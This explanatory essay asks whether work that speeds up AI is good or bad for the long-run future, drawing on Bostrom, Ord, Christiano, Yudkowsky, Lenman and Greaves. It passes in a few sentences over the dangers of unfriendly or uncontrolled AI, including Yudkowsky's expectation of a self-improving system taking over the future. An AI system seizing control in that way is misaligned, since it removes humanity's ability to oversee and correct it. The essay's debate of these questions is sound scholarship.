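# Whether advancing AI can be judged good or bad for the long run

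## What makes the sign of an act uncertain

A capability-advancing act makes more capable artificial intelligence (AI) arrive sooner than it otherwise would. Examples include a researcher finding a better way to train models, a chip maker shipping a faster processor, an engineer taking a job at a leading laboratory, and a company releasing a product that attracts investors. Ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain) both bear on whether such acts make the long-run future better or worse. The long run here includes the centuries after everyone now alive has died. Some people expect advanced AI to end disease and poverty, while others, including people who build it, think it may end humanity. Many people think either could happen, and since the early 2000s, one further argument has repeatedly been enough to reverse their judgment about whether faster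 progress is good or bad.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, Hobbhahn and Räuker count anything that shortens the wait for transformative AI as acceleration, whether or not anyone intends it. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They are mostly interested in accidental acceleration, such as when a team working on safety happens to find a more efficient training method. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, the great majority of jobs at the companies with the most capable models speed up progress. These include non-technical jobs such as marketing and fundraising, because a successful company has more to spend on its next model. The guide ranks training larger models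 with more computing power and data as the work most likely to speed up progress.

### Compared with what?

The sign of an act is positive if its total effect is good and negative if its total effect is bad. "Effect" here means counterfactual effect, the difference between the world with the act and the world without it. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR on an injured man. He survives with permanent damage to his spine, but the paramedics would have restored him to full health. The bystander's counterfactual effect is therefore the spinal damage, even though her CPR saved his life.

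Whether an act that advances AI is good or bad for the long run depends on how much sooner a capability arrives, who builds it, and what state the world is in when it arrives.

One person usually speeds up AI progress very little. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds one part in 6,000. On the crude assumption that progress scales with the number of researchers, a year's worth of it would arrive about an hour and a half early. By 2026 head counts had become a poor guide to how much one person adds. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that human attention had become the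 bottleneck. Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). One more engineer might therefore add less than one part in 6,000, because machines do a growing share of the work, or more, because human attention is scarce.

Applicants to AI companies often argue that someone else would do the work anyway, which 80,000 Hours thinks is a weak argument. A company that offers someone a job has some reason to think she will do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she may do more harm than that candidate would. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people.

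The effects of changing who builds the technology are harder to trace, because other people react. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who helped found a large funder of AI safety work and had since joined Anthropic, considers what would happen if the company announced that it was slowing down. He thinks its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier. So withdrawing would end some capability work and move some of it to rivals.

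In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a grant-maker to help design Claude's character, even though he believes AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the industry without it. In the footnotes, he cautions that simply removing Anthropic from the picture may mislead, because the company has absorbed so many people who care about safety, and one has to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. He also treats whether Anthropic's effect is good or bad as a separate question from whether his own is. To a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular role can push the other way. This is easier for someone who works on a model's character than for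 someone who makes the next model stronger.

The effect of advancing AI may depend on the state of the world when it arrives. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers an extreme case in which a burst of progress puts everything a year ahead of schedule, including science, the economy, laws and morals. Let q(1) be the quality of life in the first year, q(2) in the second, and so on up to q(T) in humanity's last year. After the burst, people skip q(1) and begin at q(2). The overall effect then depends on what happens at the end of the sequence.

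- If humanity ends on a fixed calendar date, say because an asteroid hits, people get one extra year at the finish. The total changes by q(T+1) − q(1), a gain so long as life has improved in the meantime.
- If humanity's own inventions bring about the end, the end also comes a year early. The total changes by −q(1), which is a loss as long as life today is worth living.

The burst itself is the same in both cases. Whether it is good or bad depends entirely on what eventually ends humanity, and Ord points out that people rarely consider this when they discuss the value of progress. He does not say which ending is more likely, and he adds that he is not arguing against progress.

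AI is a more complicated case than Ord's, because nobody is proposing to advance law and morals by the same amount. Advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which Ord calls differential progress, can change how long humanity lasts as well as how soon things happen. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speeding up development* describes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's useful way of sorting these effects. An act may speed up development, change its trajectory (which includes reducing the risk of extinction), or bring what he calls proximate benefits, the fairly predictable good of curing someone now. A single job at an AI company could do all three, and the effects need not have the same sign.

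### Adding up the possibilities

Nobody can observe both the world with an act and the world without it, so judging the act means working with degrees of belief. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, as Titelbaum explains in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, and usually express it as a probability. Someone who is 60 percent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.6 in rain.

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Carrying the umbrella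 is the better choice because its expected value is higher.

Now suppose that carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet is worth 2, and walking free and dry is worth 8. The order of preference and the forecast are the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. This is more than 4, so it is now better to leave it. The choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better. With AI, these differences are enormous and nobody agrees on them.

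The long-run stakes are enormous because of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the term its usual meaning of a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war that humanity recovers from does not qualify, however horrible. For someone who cares about future generations as much as the present one, those generations would lose so much in an existential catastrophe that a very small change in its probability can outweigh every other consequence of an act.

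### Small effects and unknown signs

People who argue about careers in AI tend to confuse three complaints: that an act hardly matters, that nobody knows how much it matters, and that nobody knows whether it helps or harms.

An act with little effect still has a sign. Being only one engineer among many makes a person's contribution smaller, but it doesn't determine whether that contribution is good or bad. If the joint work of 6,000 researchers is harmful, one six-thousandth of it is harmful too, and when the harm is extinction, even that share is large.

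We can also know the sign of an act without knowing the size of its effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful AI systems from theft is beneficial whether or not the company that owns them is responsible. Someone who accepts this guess may have no idea whether her security work will ever stop a thief, but she can still be confident that doing the work is better than not doing it. She needs to know the size of the effect only to compare the work with other good uses of her time.

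When it is unclear whether an act will do good or harm, a larger effect increases the possible harm as well as the possible good. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) quotes Karnofsky on the "huge uncertainty about the sign" of work in AI. For a modest project with a narrow aim, he thinks odds of 60 to 40 that it does good are reasonable. For work on the scale that attracts people to AI, he puts the odds at worse than 51 to 49, and expects them to move closer to even as people discover more considerations they should have taken into account. He was talking about AI safety work, which people take up to reduce the danger. The sign of ordinary capability work is presumably no easier to judge.

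An act that is about as likely to do good as harm is not necessarily neutral, though. In a made-up example, an act has a 51 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 51 − 49 = 2, which is slightly favourable. If the possible harm is 110 units instead, the expected value is 51 − 53.9 = −2.9, so the act is unfavourable even though it is still more likely to do good than harm.

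Someone who trusted those figures could do the calculation and act on it, as insurers do every day. A deeper problem arises when she has no grounds for choosing 51 over 49, or 110 over 100, which philosophers call cluelessness.

### Three jobs

An engineer who wants the long-run future to go as well as it can has three offers. She can join a team that trains frontier models, the most capable of their day (Speed), write timetabling software for a railway, which has nothing to do with AI (Neutral), or campaign for a pause in the development of more capable AI (Slow). She is good at all three, and pay does not affect her choice. Neutral is her baseline, so the sign of Speed depends on whether the world goes better if she chooses Speed than if she chooses Neutral.

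What might follow if she picks Speed?

1. More capable systems arrive sooner, which leaves less time to work out how to make them safe.
2. Capabilities rise in smaller steps, because her team uses new chips as they appear and leaves less of an overhang (unused hardware, money or known methods that would let AI capabilities jump once someone exploits them).
3. Her company, if it is more careful than its rivals, pulls ahead of them and gains more say over how the most powerful systems turn out.
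4. Rivals see what her team has shown to be possible, and hurry to match it.
5. She learns from the inside how frontier models work and fail, and takes that knowledge into safety research a few years later.

None of these is far-fetched, and they do not cancel out in any obvious way. 80,000 Hours calls it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, but says this rule doesn't always settle the question. Some people think such work is never acceptable until there is a plan to make the technology safe.

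Hobbhahn and Räuker trace the disagreement to beliefs about the world. They describe a range of views, starting with the view that everything that brings powerful AI closer is bad. Further along, some acceleration is tolerable as a side effect of safety work, or worthwhile if it lets safety-minded people control the technology. At the far end, faster is better, but that view requires confidence that the safety problems have answers or will have them in time. Someone who thinks the safety problems are very hard, or that powerful AI is close, should lean towards avoiding all acceleration. Someone who expects other developers to be reckless should lean towards getting control of the technology first. Hobbhahn and Räuker found no clear winner among the views that accept the safety problems as unsolved. Reasonable people can hold any of these beliefs, and the sign of Speed depends on which ones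 they hold.

Slowing AI development could also turn out to be good or bad. A pause would give safety researchers more time, but it might also let hardware accumulate or put whoever ignores it ahead.

Is any act that advances AI capabilities robustly good or robustly bad, meaning that its sign stays the same under every reasonable set of assumptions? If not, how should the engineer choose? She cannot wait for the answer, because turning down both Speed and Slow is itself a choice to stay at the railway.

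## 2003 to 2014: arguments about faster technology that keep reversing

Someone who cares about everyone who might ever live seems to have a very strong reason to speed up technology. In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) observed that an advanced civilisation could use the starlight now going into empty space to support vast numbers of people living good lives. Each year before humanity spreads beyond Earth is a year without those people. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

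- It contains about 10¹³ stars (ten trillion).
- A computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer.
- The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once.
- If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom puts that at about 10²⁹ lives for every second.

Readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer can count only biological humans, at ten billion per star. Each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion lives. By either count, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost anything a philanthropist could fund.

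Bostrom then reversed the argument. A delay loses only a small part of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas an existential catastrophe destroys nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally good, that reduction is worth one percent of the total, or 10 million years.

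By the same reasoning, a one-year speed-up is worth only as much as a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk. A crude estimate is that one more researcher brings a year's progress forward by an hour and a half. If so, the engineer who chooses Speed would cancel the whole benefit of earlier settlement if she raised extinction risk by one in six trillion. Nobody could measure or rule out an effect that small.

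Bostrom had shown that an act's effect on humanity's survival matters far more than its effect on timing. This doesn't imply that slower AI development is better, because it leaves open how speed affects survival. If developing AI faster makes humanity more likely to survive, then faster is better by the same reasoning.

His conclusion also depends on adding up value across people and not discounting it heavily because it lies far in the future. Someone with a person-affecting view, for whom an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here usually those now alive, has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom thought this gave speed more importance, a point he took up again in a 2026 paper. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the future that extinction would cancel,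 as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* explains, although he coined it for the cost of delay.)

### Changing the order

Bostrom had already argued in *Existential Risks* that a ban on a dangerous technology is unlikely to hold when the technology has large commercial potential and the world has many independent powers. People have more control over how fast each technology comes than over whether it comes, and perhaps also over which comes first. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean having vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ready before many people can make a biological weapon.

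In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg uses two imaginary histories to show that the same inventions can be less dangerous if they arrive in a different order. If people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages, the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics. If they had built space rockets before nuclear weapons, they might have had settlements on other planets by the time a nuclear war could threaten extinction.

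Both writers rely on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. He supposes that humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg checked this against past attempts at control, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and found no ban that worked completely. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and one authority decides. Frontier AI needs very large data centres, but many people want it and no single authority is in charge.

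Differential development is hard to apply when one technology is both a danger and a protection. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could help with other dangers, for example by shortening the time between the first self-replicating nanomachines and an adequate defence against them. By 2014 he thought AI should probably come a little later than it otherwise would.

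### The nanotechnology ladder

In his Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) discusses why such judgments keep changing. He describes a hiker with a map and compass who is fine-tuning her direction and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so her careful adjustments are worthless.

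The loose magnet is a crucial consideration, an argument or fact that, if she took it into account, would overturn her conclusion about what to do. When a series of crucial considerations push in alternating directions, Bostrom calls the series a deliberation ladder. His main example is whether to put more money into nanotechnology, here meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. Several of the steps come from the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

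1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could transform medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it. Armies and terrorists could use it to make weapons that threaten human survival, and that outweighs better factories.
3. Fund it. Someone will develop it sooner or later, so if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it and the danger will be greater.
4. Don't add funding. The responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare.
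5. Fund it as heavily as possible. Hardly anyone is preparing, and nobody will start until a huge project is under way. A project that begins early has less to build on and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare.
6. Don't fund it. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove much of the danger of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do nothing about the dangers of superintelligence. Nanotechnology should therefore come later.
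7. Don't oppose the funding either. Opponents would make enemies among scientists, and a small group has a better chance of persuading scientists to add safeguards than of changing a national budget.

The least intuitive argument is that starting a project early can give people more time to prepare, even though the technology arrives sooner. Suppose that a project launched in 2015 would take 20 years, and one launched in 2025, with better tools, would take 12. The early project would finish in 2035, two years before the late one, but people would have 20 years from its launch to prepare instead of 12. Someone who opposes funding the early project because it brings the technology sooner is wrong, in this case, to assume that this means less preparation.

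Bostrom saw no reason to think the seventh step was the last. Someone could support the funding after three steps and oppose it after four without making a mistake in any of them.

The ladder exaggerates the problem in one respect, because each new step overrides all the earlier ones. In an expected-value calculation, each argument would add or subtract some amount, and many would not change whether the total was positive or negative. But the calculation requires estimating the size of every effect, and nobody knows how much preparation an early start would allow.

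### The same ladder for AI

Bostrom wrote "X-Tech" instead of "nanotechnology" on his slides so that his audience could try the ladder on other technologies. Most of the ladder applies to AI research, with one important reversal.

| Step | The argument applied to AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefits | Faster AI would speed up medicine and science | Yes |
| 2. Dangers | Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Yes, and the AI itself may be the threat as well as the people who use it |
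| 3. Someone will build it | If careful developers hold back, careless ones will lead | Yes, if the careful ones really are more careful |
| 4. Already ahead | Extra effort only leaves less time to prepare | Only for a developer with a comfortable lead |
| 5. Early start | Serious preparation begins only once a huge project exists | Not any more, because the huge projects exist |
| 6. Order of arrival | Superintelligence could reduce the danger of other technologies | Yes, but it now favours speed |
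| 7. Making enemies | Opponents lose influence over the people who build AI | Yes, but it is about campaigning, not about AI |

In 2014, someone could have argued that only a major push towards advanced AI would make people take its dangers seriously. That push has since happened, and AI safety is now a career, so an engineer at a frontier lab can no longer justify her work this way. She could still make the narrower argument that safety researchers need strong models to study, which is a reason to want them sooner.

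The order in which technologies should arrive can be a reason either to hurry superintelligence or to delay it. Superintelligence ought to come before nanotechnology, which counts against advancing nanotechnology and, as Bostrom concluded in 2002, is a reason to hurry superintelligence. But other things ought to come before superintelligence, which favours delay. By 2014 Bostrom wanted people to have more insight into what they were building and more international coordination to keep them from using it in a war. He also wanted faster progress on the control problem, which is how to keep an AI more capable than its makers doing what they intend.

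The warning about making enemies matters to her only if she is considering Slow. She could lose the goodwill of AI researchers by campaigning for a pause, whether or not a pause would be good for the world.

### Tentative signs

Bostrom wanted signposts for people trying to reduce existential risk, similar to the rough signs chess players use to judge a position. A player cannot follow every possible line to the end of the game, so she looks a few moves ahead and checks things such as who has more pieces and whose king is safer. A good signpost has to be easy to recognise, and we need strong reasons to believe that more of it is better. "Maximise expected value" fails because it doesn't help with any particular act. The number of people in a lecture room also fails because, although it is easy to count, nobody knows whether a fuller room is better for the world.

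He offered a list of guesses, which he called very tentative, about whether more of something would be good. He left aside whether anyone can do much about it.

- He wanted more or faster: solutions to the control problem, biological enhancement of human intelligence, international peace and cooperation, growth of the effective altruism movement, and a longer lead for whoever is ahead in AI.
- He wanted less or slower: computer hardware, AI, nanotechnology and, with less confidence, synthetic biology and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer).
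- He could not tell: economic growth, and the prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes, which do harm but may also teach people to guard against larger ones.

Bostrom had two reasons for wanting slower progress in hardware. Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. They might also let people build it by brute force without understanding what they were doing. He didn't think these reasons were decisive, because someone who expects nanotechnology to kill everyone soon might want to gamble on AI as early as possible.

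*Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that his view of hardware depends heavily on how two risks compare. He judged the danger of carrying on without advanced AI to be low compared with the danger of the transition to it, so waiting would add relatively little risk. Kenzi Amodei replied by pointing to the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that would explain why we see no other civilisations in space. If it lies ahead of us and is something other than AI, waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom thought.

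Two of Bostrom's signs may conflict for the engineer. If Speed is a job at the leading company, she would lengthen its lead, which Bostrom hoped would be many years so that the company could slow down at the end and add safety measures. But she would also bring AI sooner, which he thought was bad. At a company in second place, she would narrow the lead and bring AI sooner, both bad on his list.

People far from any AI lab face the same difficulty. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues don't have to type in every address for each announcement. The main long-run effect of making the department more efficient might be that AI arrives slightly sooner, and he thought she might well have made the world worse in expectation. The railway job has a similar problem, since better timetables help the economy grow and he couldn't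 tell whether growth was good. The engineer can still treat that job as a neutral baseline, but taking it would also affect the long-run future.

### Why private life is easier

People rarely discover that eating regularly or looking after their families was a mistake. Bostrom's main explanation is that we have had a lot of practice at ordinary life. Billions of people have tried to live well, and we can learn from their results. Evolution may also have shaped us to want things we can get. Nobody has practised helping civilisations millions of years from now, where most of the value lies for someone who counts everyone equally.

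Personal preferences also level off as the stakes grow. Hardly anyone thinks that raising a thousand children would be a thousand times better than raising one, so a remote chance of an astronomically large outcome doesn't change a family's plans. An impartial person's preferences don't level off this way, and she may not even know how to add up the good in the world if the universe is infinite.

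Bostrom's other explanations are about timing. Humanity may be approaching a turning point, such as the arrival of superintelligence, that is close enough to influence but too far off to see clearly. Philosophers also acquired some of their tools for finding crucial considerations only recently, and are still using them to find new considerations. If timing is the cause, the reversals should become rarer as the turning point gets closer and philosophers find fewer new considerations. But they may never stop if the cause is lack of practice, because people can't make repeated attempts at shaping the far future.

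He had no crisp answer to what people should do in the meantime, but suggested several partial remedies.

- Avoid hasty acts, especially irrevocable ones.
- Pay for more analysis, in the hope of finding the missing considerations.
- Change your mind less than a new argument seems to demand, since another may be on its way.
- Give each moral theory you find plausible a say in proportion to its probability, as if the theories had delegates in a parliament.
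- Give more weight to nearer and more personal aims while the impartial ones are unstable.
- Help civilisation to think better and use its powers wisely, in preference to giving it more power.

Being wary of new arguments would make the engineer less confident that Speed is good or that it is bad, but it wouldn't help her decide which it is. The advice about irrevocable acts is more useful to her, because she can't take back a training method once other people know about it, though she can resign from a job.

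### The dispute over growth

Bostrom's uncertainty about economic growth was part of an existing argument. A year earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) whether a stagnating economy might be good news. FAI stands for friendly AI, roughly a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it improves itself. Yudkowsky had grown up believing that economic growth was good, and he still believed this for any future of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on whether someone built friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one.

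He thought friendly AI would need a long series of insights, each building on the last, so ten times as many researchers would not finish ten times as fast. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to cobble together from separate pieces, which many people can work on at once, and more likely to benefit from brute computing power. A richer world has more researchers and more computers, so he expected growth to help unfriendly AI more. He wanted the deadline to be 2055 instead of 2035. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help the economy grow. He wasn't suggesting that anyone sabotage it, which he thought would be risky and have very little effect.

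Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, had a slightly different reason for the same worry. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases, people have done only 100 units on friendly AI by then, but growth leaves about 65 fewer years in which something might change the ratio.

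The researcher Paul Christiano replied that the effect was tiny even if it existed. He broke Yudkowsky's argument into five claims, including that the choice between friendly and unfriendly AI matters more than anything else and that boosting the economy today noticeably changes how people do AI research. He didn't see how anyone could give any of the five a probability above one half, and he put the probability that all five were true at less than 1 percent. He roughly estimated that a 1 percent increase in productivity would make the future 0.00002 percent worse. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war to be several orders of magnitude larger.

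Yudkowsky objected that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking it into enough steps, even an event that has already happened, and that some of Christiano's steps were unnecessary. He put the odds at 5 to 1 or better that the long-run future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that friendly AI is harder to speed up by adding people than other AI, and about 10 to 1 that growth affects AI research at all. As probabilities, these multiply to between a half and two thirds. His estimate and Christiano's differed by a factor of at least 50, although each had read the other's arguments closely.

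Christiano also argued in favor of growth because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as educating their children, governing themselves and understanding the world, more than it speeds up wars, accidents, ageing and natural disasters. A fast-growing world should therefore go through fewer of these harms on its way to any given technology. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete story in which this led to safer AI. He doubted that the world of 2013 would be better prepared if it had reached the same level of development ten years earlier.

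Part of the disagreement was about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself very quickly and take over the future. Christiano thought this unlikely, but even in that case he expected better-educated people who were not fighting a war to make better decisions about when to switch such a system on. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question his view but not reject it.

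In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) responded to people much keener on growth than he was, who reasoned that because progress has made life better for centuries, more of it should make the long-run future better too. He agreed that progress improves life at the time and leads to further progress, and that this explains the historical record. But he argued that progress must eventually level off, citing the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 percent of its present rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life, every atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. Our distant descendants will live after progress has levelled off, whether it was fast or slow. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but later events would then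 have happened as they did, a hundred years sooner.

Faster progress would still help if the main dangers came from outside. A critic in the comments mentioned asteroids, as Ord later did for Forethought. Christiano put the combined chance of a decisive natural disaster or contact with aliens at less than 0.01 percent a year. Getting through the dangerous period a year sooner avoids one year of that risk, so general progress has a small positive value. He thought people create almost all the serious dangers themselves, and faster progress brings those forward at nearly the same rate as the means of dealing with them. (Economists later built formal models of this, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where even a short stagnation can do lasting damage.)

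Christiano considered differential progress about ten times as important as progress in general. He called faster AI a huge boon for the present generation, but thought understanding where AI was going probably mattered more. His argument that progress is close to neutral in the long run applies only when everything advances together, so the engineer can learn little from it about Speed.

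## 2016: simple and complex cluelessness

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how large the effects of growth were, but both assumed that people could name the effects that mattered. The philosopher James Lenman had questioned that assumption in his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Lenman argued that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of most acts, so consequentialists cannot tell which acts are right.

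### The bandit and the dog

*Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, quotes Lenman's story about a bandit named Richard who raids a village in southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have been born if Richard had killed her.

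Almost anyone in Angie's generation could have been the ancestor of Hitler that she was. Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places for that generation, far more than the number of people alive at the time, so the same people must fill many places. Shiller points out that Hitler was a descendant of most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century.

Much smaller acts also change who is born. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the change in timing will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The different child grows up, affects other people's timing and has different children. If the number of changed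 people doubles in each generation, one changed birth becomes more than a thousand in ten generations and more than a million in twenty.

A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, sets out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and nearly all consequences are hidden, then we can hardly ever know whether someone acted rightly. This applies even to Hitler, since the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. But we do know that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism must be false.

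Consequentialists usually reply that people should go by expected value, and that effects nobody can foresee make no difference to it. Lenman also has an example against this reply. Suppose the Allies must choose between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better than the other for defeating Hitler, but nobody knows which. The only known difference is that a landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. If the unknown effects make no difference, the Allies should choose the other beach to spare the dog. Lenman thinks the dog's leg is at best an extremely weak reason, given what is at stake, and that for a consequentialist even saving a life matters very little compared with the unseen effects.

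The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), replies that the example seems persuasive mainly because the stakes, a dog's leg, are so small. If landing at beach A would kill a hundred civilians, and nothing else favored either beach, the Allies should obviously choose beach B. Similarly, we should stop a suicide bomber from detonating a nuclear device in Manhattan, even though saving the city will change who is born later and might produce another Hitler. Cowen concludes that uncertainty about the distant future is a reason to give less weight to small benefits, but not to large ones.

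He also points out that we are rarely as ignorant as the Allies in Lenman's story. Suppose all they know about the beaches is that beach A would be better in a windstorm, which is unlikely but possible. That is enough reason to choose A.

Cowen's first reply gives the engineer little help, because she is uncertain about the benefit she cares about most, a better chance that humanity survives. The windstorm is closer to her situation, since she knows something about how faster AI might affect survival. But some of what she knows favours Speed, and some favours staying at the railway.

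### The principle of indifference

Greaves accepts much of what Lenman says about actual consequences. She doesn't think they fade with time, or that the good and bad ones are likely to cancel out. Nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past. But expected value depends on our credences, and Greaves argues that the hidden effects leave it unchanged.

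Suppose helping the old lady across the road has a one-in-a-million chance of leading, through some chain of meetings and births, to a dictator in the 22nd century who does a billion units of harm. Suppose walking past her has the same chance. The expected harm is 1,000 units either way, so helping her is still the better choice, even if it does only one unit of good.

This works only if the two chances are exactly equal. If helping made the dictator more likely by just two in a billion, the extra expected harm would be two units, and Greaves should walk past.

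To justify treating them as equal, she relies on a version of the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give both the same credence. If all you know is that someone is about to toss a coin, your credence in heads should be one half.

The principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that each cover is a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book will be red, so your credence in red should apparently be one half. But red is also one of, say, ten possible colours, and you have no evidence favouring any of them, so your credence should be one tenth. Lenman and many philosophers of probability concluded that the principle is false.

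Greaves thinks they went too far, because the contradictions show only that the principle fails in its most general form. Statisticians interpreting a medical trial usually start from a flat prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before any data come in. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about what a test result means. Elinor Mason had defended a similar view in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004). She didn't think anyone could defend the principle independently, but she argued that practical reasoning would be impossible without it.

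Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted version that is true, but she thinks we can still recognise cases where it applies. It doesn't apply to the books, because there is no natural way to divide up the colours, but it does apply to the old lady. Every story in which helping her leads to a dictator has an equally plausible, exact counterpart in which walking past does, so it would be very strange to believe one more than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no problem for consequentialists or anyone else.

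### Reasons that don't mirror each other

Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons on both sides. Greaves gives three conditions for a choice between two acts, A and B.

1. Some reasons suggest that A has a systematic tendency to lead to substantially better unforeseeable consequences than B.
2. Other reasons suggest that B has such a tendency.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons.

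Her example is giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it among the best in the world, using a standard calculation based only on the deaths it prevents among children under five. But preventing those deaths also affects population size. A child who survives adds one person for perhaps 60 years and may later have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have, in ways that are hard to estimate.

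If saving a child's life makes the population larger, that could be good or bad, since there are reasonable arguments both that the world is underpopulated and that it is overpopulated. Either way, the effect on everyone else could be much larger than the benefit to the child. Greaves finds it callous to suggest that saving children could do more harm than good overall, but she doesn't think we can rule it out.

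The principle of indifference doesn't help here because the opposing arguments aren't symmetrical. The argument that more people put pressure on land and water rests on different evidence from the argument that more people have more ideas, and either could turn out to be much stronger. Greaves says no plausible principle requires people to give a claim a credence of one half whenever the arguments for and against it are inconclusive. For example, a jury that hears conflicting witnesses doesn't have to conclude that the defendant is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent.

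One change to Cowen's beach example shows the difference. Suppose the Allies also know that beach B would be better in thick fog, and they have no forecast for wind or fog. They now know more than when they knew only about the windstorm, but they are less sure where to land.

### What the engineer can ignore

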